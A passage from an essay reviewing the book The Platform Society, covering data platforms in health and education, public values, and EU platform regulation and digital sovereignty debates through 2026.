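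Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison reaches multistate settlement of bankruptcy claims against 23andMe* (2026) lists the conditions for the company's new owner, now called 23andMe Research Institute. The institute must accept privacy laws without exception, improve security, add an advisory board and keep letting customers delete their data. The states also settled a separate claim over a 2023 breach that exposed the data of 6.9 million customers. That settlement was for $18 million, according to the New Hampshire Attorney General, in addition to a class-action settlement of $46.75 million.

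The book's privacy warning proved right, although it concerned a successful company selling access to its data, whereas 23andMe failed and sold everything. The sale also casts doubt on the idea that such a database is a gold mine. Genentech paid 20,000 dollars per profile, while TTAM paid about 24 dollars per customer for nearly the whole company. A drug company will evidently pay far more for data on people with a particular disease than a buyer will pay for data on customers in general. TTAM is a nonprofit, but that doesn't settle who may study the data.

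PatientsLikeMe, the second platform, described itself as for-profit with a "not-just-for-profit attitude". Its 600,000 members recorded symptoms and treatments and exchanged advice, and the company sold anonymised data to more than eighty partners. About 160 members with the nerve disease ALS tried lithium after Italian researchers suggested that it might slow the disease. Within nine months their records indicated that it didn't, and three conventional trials later found the same. Critics objected that the patients had selected themselves and knew what they were taking. The later trials support the lithium result, but they don't show that the method is reliable in general. In 2019 the American insurance group UnitedHealth bought PatientsLikeMe, which had warned members on its website that insurers might use health data against them.

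Parkinson mPower was a nonprofit study that used iPhones to measure tremor, balance, memory and gait. It could recruit thousands of participants where a clinical trial might have 500, but iPhone owners tend to be younger and richer than most people with Parkinson's. Van Dijck and colleagues complain that its website did not explain who would have access to the data. The organisers had opened much of the data to qualified outside researchers in 2016, with participants' consent, so mPower is a better example of a workable compromise than the book suggests.

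### Personalised schools and online courses

A former head of personalisation at Google founded AltSchool in 2013. In 2017 it ran six very small schools with money from Mark Zuckerberg's foundation and Peter Thiel's venture fund. Each pupil had a tablet or laptop and a weekly "playlist" of tasks, while more than a hundred technicians and data scientists refined the software. The investors hoped to sell the software to public schools across the country.

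Van Dijck and colleagues accept that a teacher can use data to help a child who reads well but struggles with fractions. They object to a system in which individual tasks replace a shared curriculum and engineers take over judgements that belong to teachers. They contrast this system with *Bildung*, the German ideal of educating knowledgeable citizens as well as skilled workers. They also fear that records of how a child learns could one day reach employers. They admit that the effects of such teaching were "scarcely researched", so they identify a conflict of values but do not show whether pupils learned more or less. AltSchool stopped running schools in 2019 and became a software business under another name.

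Coursera separated university courses from the full degree programme, much as Facebook separated news articles from the newspaper. Universities make and pay for the courses, and Coursera distributes them around the world. Van Dijck, Poell and de Waal feared that this would weaken equal access, teachers' control over their courses and public oversight of diplomas, especially if Coursera built its own accreditation system. Coursera has since become a listed company, but universities still award the degrees on its site, so it depends on the system it was supposed to bypass. The authors' concern still applies to the job certificates it offers from companies such as Google. In 2021 the for-profit company 2U acquired edX, Coursera's nonprofit rival, which the book had already described as under pressure to expand.

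### What the cases can establish

None of the four studies has a comparison group. The health chapter comes closest, because its three platforms have different kinds of owners, but they also differ in what they collect and from whom, so it is unclear which differences are due to ownership. Van Dijck and colleagues also chose platforms that were already attracting attention, and in 2017 platforms often attracted attention because investors had high hopes for them. The six small private schools in the education chapter, for example, were not a good guide to American primary education.

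The book's cases are more reliable on what a company can do to the people who depend on it than on what will happen to whole sectors. Facebook could cut a publisher's traffic, Uber could use software to dismiss a driver, and 23andMe's customers could not choose who would own their DNA records next. The warnings about schools and universities have been less accurate so far, since AltSchool did not remake primary schools and Coursera did not replace universities. Judging what will happen to public transport requires evidence the book doesn't have.

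AltSchool, 23andMe and BuzzFeed News each worked within one sector, so their failures count less against the book's claim that the greatest power lies in the infrastructure that sectoral platforms and publishers use. A school that never bought AltSchool's software may still use Google's laptops and classroom tools. Testing the claim about infrastructure would mean comparing schools, hospitals or newsrooms that rely heavily on the five companies with similar ones that do not.

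## Public values and who should defend them

In chapter 7, van Dijck, Poell and de Waal ask who should protect the values that platforms put under pressure. They want companies, civil society and governments to share the task, with governments ultimately responsible.

The idea of public value comes from writers on public management. Mark Moore (1995) used it to mean what an organisation contributes to society for the common good. Barry Bozeman (2007) linked the common good to norms that people form together. A company can therefore create public value just as a ministry can, but neither can decide alone what counts as valuable.

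Privacy, safety and accuracy mostly concern people as consumers, while fairness, equality, solidarity and democratic control concern society as a whole. A service can damage these collective values while pleasing all its users. For example, a personal health profile may help a doctor diagnose a patient sooner, but if an insurer uses the same profile to charge disabled people more, this weakens the solidarity behind health insurance. Early debate about platforms focused on consumers, as van Dijck (2021) recalls in *Governing trust in European platform societies*, and collective values became prominent only as platforms reached deeper into institutions.

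### The values in the design

The book's case for public action starts from the claim that a platform's design carries values. Facebook, for example, once offered only two options for gender. After criticism it added more, which loosened a social convention and gave the company more detailed data about its users.

*The Platform Society* argues that the American ecosystem as a whole carries libertarian values, under which individuals organise their own lives in communities they choose and owe little to the state. Most European countries rely more on public institutions and collective provision. The two outlooks collide when, for instance, Uber calls itself a digital service and so avoids an employer's contributions to pensions and social security. Because neither outlook is neutral, the book calls for people to state which values are at stake in each setting and negotiate over them. It notes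 that fairness in health care means something different from fairness in a self-driving car.

Companies and their supporters often present a private interest as a public benefit. In 2015 Tyler O'Neil, whom the book places at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, praised Uber for helping people share rides and so reduce carbon emissions. O'Neil contrasted this with "big government" measures such as narrower streets and fines, and credited Uber with "empowering customers to make their own decisions". In the passage the book quotes, O'Neil presents Uber as a neutral helper and does not mention its commission or its interest in weaker regulation. O'Neil also assumes that sharing rides reduces emissions, which is true if the passengers would otherwise have driven alone but not if they would have taken the bus.

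Plantin lists similar arguments: ride-hailing is cheap, health apps empower patients, and anyone can take an online course. All are partly true, which makes them useful to companies that want to avoid public obligations.

The contrast between America and Europe is too neat. Van Dijck, Poell and de Waal expected no serious effort from the Republican administration then in office to curb the Big Five. But that administration's Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, and the Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook two months later. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, although Meta won its case in 2025. The label "libertarian" overlooks America's own tradition of opposing private monopolies.

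### What companies and civil society can do

Van Dijck, Poell and de Waal ask companies to open all three mechanisms to scrutiny. Drivers should be able to find out how ratings affect the work they receive, and voters should be able to see who paid for a political advertisement. They compare platforms with the banks that sold incomprehensible mortgages before the 2008 crisis, and add that transparency achieves little unless somebody has to answer for what it reveals.

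The Platform Society also argues that companies have a commercial reason to cooperate, because losing public trust costs them money. In March 2018 a whistleblower revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data from 50 million Facebook profiles, and Facebook lost almost 10 per cent of its market value. But its shares had recovered by May, so distrust alone seems to put little pressure on a company that people find hard to avoid.

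Individual users have little influence unless they take a case to the European Court of Justice. The Austrian campaigner Max Schrems did so, and the court struck down two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, one in 2015 and the other in 2020. Groups of users can also put pressure on advertisers, on whom Facebook and Google depend.

Civil society can build alternatives too. Trebor Scholz, a scholar of digital labour, proposes "platform cooperativism", in which drivers, schools or neighbourhoods own and govern the platforms they use. Cooperatives can keep decisions and earnings with the people who do the work, but they rarely grow beyond a city and lack the global business model that attracts venture capital. Wikipedia is the best-known nonprofit with a global audience. Gabriël van Rosmalen argues in *Governing the Digital Society*, a 2025 volume that van Dijck co-edited,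 that lawmakers and local governments could help cooperatives grow.

Many public institutions, such as universities, hospitals and statistics offices, publish their data for anyone to use, and technology companies benefit without having to share their own data in return. Scientists may then have to buy data that the public produced. Public institutions also use software that conflicts with their principles. In *Creating PublicSpaces*, Bogaerts, van Dijck and Zuckerman (2023) describe a method for dealing with such conflicts, the Digital Power Wash, and suggest that organisations guided by values could lead the building of public infrastructure.

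### Governments as regulators, users and developers

When the book appeared, regulators mostly handled one problem at a time. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google 2.4 billion euros for favouring its own shopping service, and in 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) strengthened privacy rights. Neither measure fully addressed power that spans several sectors. The authors therefore want governments to connect privacy, competition, labour, tax and consumer law, and to hire people who understand the law and the technology.

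Governments can also be demanding users. A school that requires pupils to use Google's software has made a decision about their privacy, even if it didn't mean to. In 2021 two Dutch education bodies, SURF and SIVON, negotiated privacy changes with Google after an assessment found serious risks in its school software. One school could hardly have done this alone. Van Dijck now lists negotiation as one of four strategies for Europe, along with regulation, investment and stimulating alternatives, according to Bruns's (2025) notes on an October 2025 lecture, in *Towards a Eurostack of Sovereign Digital Infrastructures Embedding Public Values*.

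Governments can act as developers by building their own services. Estonia offers tax, health, land and library services through a single portal. The authors also imagine public components that private platforms would have to include, such as a digital taxi meter open to accountants. But public projects can fail. Britain closed its identity service, Verify, in 2023 after far fewer people signed up than planned.

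The most original proposal in the chapter is a public register of data flows, modelled on a cadastre, the official record of land ownership. It would show who owns data, who can see them and who may use them. People could keep some data private and release other data on conditions such as anonymity or nonprofit use. Registered "data accountants" might check the entries.

Data would be harder to register than land, because a company can copy them, merge them with other data and draw conclusions about people who never released any. A complete register of data flows would also be highly sensitive. The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since 2023, is much more modest. It provides for public registers of organisations that act as neutral go-betweens for data or collect donated data for the common good, but it does not track the flows.

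### When values conflict

Finger, in *Digital Governance Book Review*, admires the analysis in *The Platform Society* but calls the book "weak on remedies". If platforms should embody public values, Finger asks, "which ones? whose values?" Finger also thinks the book offers an ethical answer to a structural problem and seeks to guide companies rather than regulate them. The last complaint is unfair, since the book calls for oversight of algorithms and data flows and for stronger antitrust law. Finger's question about whose values is much harder to answer from the book.

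Patients invoke privacy to protect their medical records, while Airbnb and Uber have invoked it to keep data from cities. The authors advise negotiators to state the values on each side, but give no rule for choosing between them. They say they "cannot offer a blueprint" and that democratic debate has to settle such matters. In 2025, van Dijck and colleagues again argued that nobody can buy public values "off the shelf", because governing means balancing privacy against security, or fairness against efficiency.

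This is a reasonable view of democracy, but a debate has to end in a decision, and it matters who makes it. EU lawmakers eventually made the decision on holiday rentals. Since May 2026, a regulation has required rental platforms to send public authorities data on lettings in areas where hosts must register. The regulation gives cities much of what Amsterdam had requested without success.

Van Dijck cites Germany's 2020 coronavirus tracing app as a case in which people negotiated values at every stage of design. Its developers had to choose between central storage, which would have given health authorities more information, and storage on people's own phones, which protected privacy better. The German government first favoured central storage but changed its mind in April 2020, after privacy experts objected and Apple declined to change iPhone settings that hindered this approach. The decision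 may well have been right, but Apple had come close to having a veto over an elected government.

The same imbalance makes shared responsibility hard to believe in. According to Diggit Magazine's *Professor José van Dijck on today's 'platform society'*, van Dijck argues that Facebook cannot be solely responsible for fake news and hate speech, and so should not have to solve these problems alone. That is a good reason to involve others, but it doesn't give them any power. An Uber driver, for example, does not negotiate with the company as an equal, and Miconi criticises the book for paying very little attention to conflict between capital and labour.

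Van Dijck, Poell and de Waal call shared responsibility a "noble ideal" that is "not a reality". According to Bruns, van Dijck acknowledged in the 2025 lecture that civil society groups have much less power in negotiations because they tend not to control digital infrastructure. This leaves governments with the largest share of the responsibility, and Finger doubts that they can fulfill it because they rely on the same platforms.

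### The EU's platform laws

The EU has since passed two laws that meet several of the book's demands. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates "gatekeepers", large companies whose services businesses use to reach customers. A company normally qualifies if one of its core services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and the company has either a market value of at least 75 billion euros or annual EU turnover of at least 7.5 billion. In September 2023 the Commission named six gatekeepers: the Big Five and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. All of the Big Five, including Apple, met the same legal test of size and role, despite the differences in business model that Miconi stressed.

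The DMA also forbids gatekeepers from combining personal data from their core services with data from other services unless the user consents. This addresses van Dijck, Poell and de Waal's worry about data combined across sectors. The consent exception is a weakness, because the three had good reason to doubt that people understand what they agree to.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers content, advertising and recommendations. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they create for elections and fundamental rights, undergo independent audits and keep a public archive of advertisements. They must also give researchers access to data and offer a feed not based on profiling. The DSA also gives some responsibility to expert "trusted flaggers", whose reports of illegal content get priority. Jacob van de Kerkhof, another contributor to the volume by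 van Dijck and colleagues, sees a tension between this arrangement and freedom of expression.

The Commission did not issue its first fines under the DMA until April 2025. It fined Apple 500 million euros for preventing app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta 200 million for making users choose between paying and accepting personalised advertising. Each fine was worth roughly half a day of the company's worldwide revenue, although the law allows up to 10 per cent of a year's. The first DSA fine followed in December 2025, when the Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for keeping a deficient advertising archive and obstructing researchers. Van Dijck, Poell and de Waal had asked for platforms to be open about advertising and to researchers.

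American companies have fought back politically. Helberger, van Dijck and de Vreese report in *Europe wrote the AI rulebook. Can it deliver on its ambitions?* (2025) that Apple wants the EU to replace the DMA and that Mark Zuckerberg promised to work with President Trump against foreign governments that pursue American firms. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" that would loosen parts of the GDPR and delay the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems by up to sixteen months. It would not change the main rules of the DSA or the DMA.

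The Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to large platforms across many sectors, so they go well beyond the measures of 2017. They still fall short of the single approach the book calls for. The European Commission enforces the DMA and supervises the largest platforms under the DSA, but national authorities handle most privacy and labour cases, and holiday rentals and platform work have their own rules.

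Cloud computing, on which many other services depend, is another gap. The Commission named no cloud service in its first list of gatekeepers and did not open investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services until November 2025. In a chapter of the 2025 volume, Lisanne Hummel argues that the AI Act has a similar gap because its focus on high-risk sectors overlooks the power of big technology companies over the early stages of AI development.

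### Europe between two ecosystems

In the epilogue, van Dijck, Poell and de Waal place Europe between an American ecosystem that serves the market and a state-controlled Chinese one led by companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. The ideologies differ, but the technology works in much the same way. Van Dijck repeated this comparison in the lecture that Bruns summarises, calling the two systems mirror images, one built on corporate surveillance and the other on state surveillance. Europe owns no major platform in either and relies mostly on American ones.

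This account leaves out most of the world, as *The Platform Society* acknowledges. Other countries were already trying the kind of public development it recommends. In 2016 India launched UPI, a shared payment system backed by its central bank, on which private apps run. Brazil's central bank followed with Pix in 2020. Both operate on a far larger scale than Estonia's services. Poell has since looked further afield and, according to the University of Amsterdam, is developing a project on generative AI and creative work with colleagues from around the world, drawing on postcolonial and decolonial theory.

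The European digital identity wallet is the EU's attempt at shared public infrastructure. Under a 2024 regulation, every member state must offer a wallet by the end of 2026. People will be able to use this phone app to prove who they are, or just a single fact such as their age, and very large platforms must accept it when users choose it over other logins. The book warned that Facebook and Google were quickly taking over identification, and the wallet is a response, across sectors, to one of its most specific recommendations. But the wallet will run mainly on phones with Apple's or Google's operating system, and people may stay with the logins they know.

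Public logins can also depend on private suppliers. Cursor's *Universities and government join forces on digital autonomy* reports that the Dutch government blocked an American buyer from acquiring Solvinity, the company behind the national login DigiD.

### Van Dijck on digital sovereignty and AI

In a 2025 interview with the Dutch academy of sciences (KNAW), *Europe has lost its digital sovereignty, and here's how to reclaim it*, van Dijck described how this dependence grew. Fifteen years earlier, fourteen Dutch universities each had a computing centre. By 2025 only the Snellius supercomputer in Amsterdam remained, and most university data had moved to American clouds, which are cheap to join but expensive to leave. The EU's Data Act will ban fees for switching provider from January 2027, but it can't restore the expertise universities gave up.

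Van Dijck also feared that companies could train AI on stored data, and that the US government could read European data or use a "kill switch" to block access to it. She overstated the government's power to read data. The American Cloud Act lets authorities demand data through legal orders, even from servers in Europe, but it does not give them access to everything. The act does not provide a kill switch either, although American sanctions could force a company to cut off a customer.

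Helberger and colleagues want the EU to enforce its AI rules rather than postpone them. They argue that doctors, farmers and journalists will buy European AI more readily if they trust the law governing it. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence that the added trust would outweigh the cost of compliance. They argue more convincingly that replacing an American cloud giant with a European one would not make Europe more democratic. To make it more democratic, they want open standards, a right for citizens to contest decisions, and the freedom not to use AI. Jacobin's *Tech Companies Can't Build Public Digital Sovereignty* (2026) similarly warns that the EU's plans rely on private capital and may leave public institutions with little real autonomy.

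Van Dijck has moved towards building as well as regulating. According to the abstract of her October 2025 lecture, in the University of Hamburg's *How to Achieve Digital Sovereignty in Europe?* (2025), Europe has focused on regulation and neglected building alternatives. Digital Watch's *European Approaches to Digital Sovereignty* (2026) reports that many speakers at a European conference session agreed that the DMA, DSA, GDPR and AI Act will not be enough without investment and trusted infrastructure.

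In the speech that Cursor covered, Van Dijck told Dutch universities that leaving the big technology companies will require money and many more IT staff, and that the replacements will be harder to use. Krewer (2025) argues in *Looking for an Exit* that negotiations over the EU budget that starts in 2028 will test whether Europe is willing to pay for shared digital resources as lasting public infrastructure.
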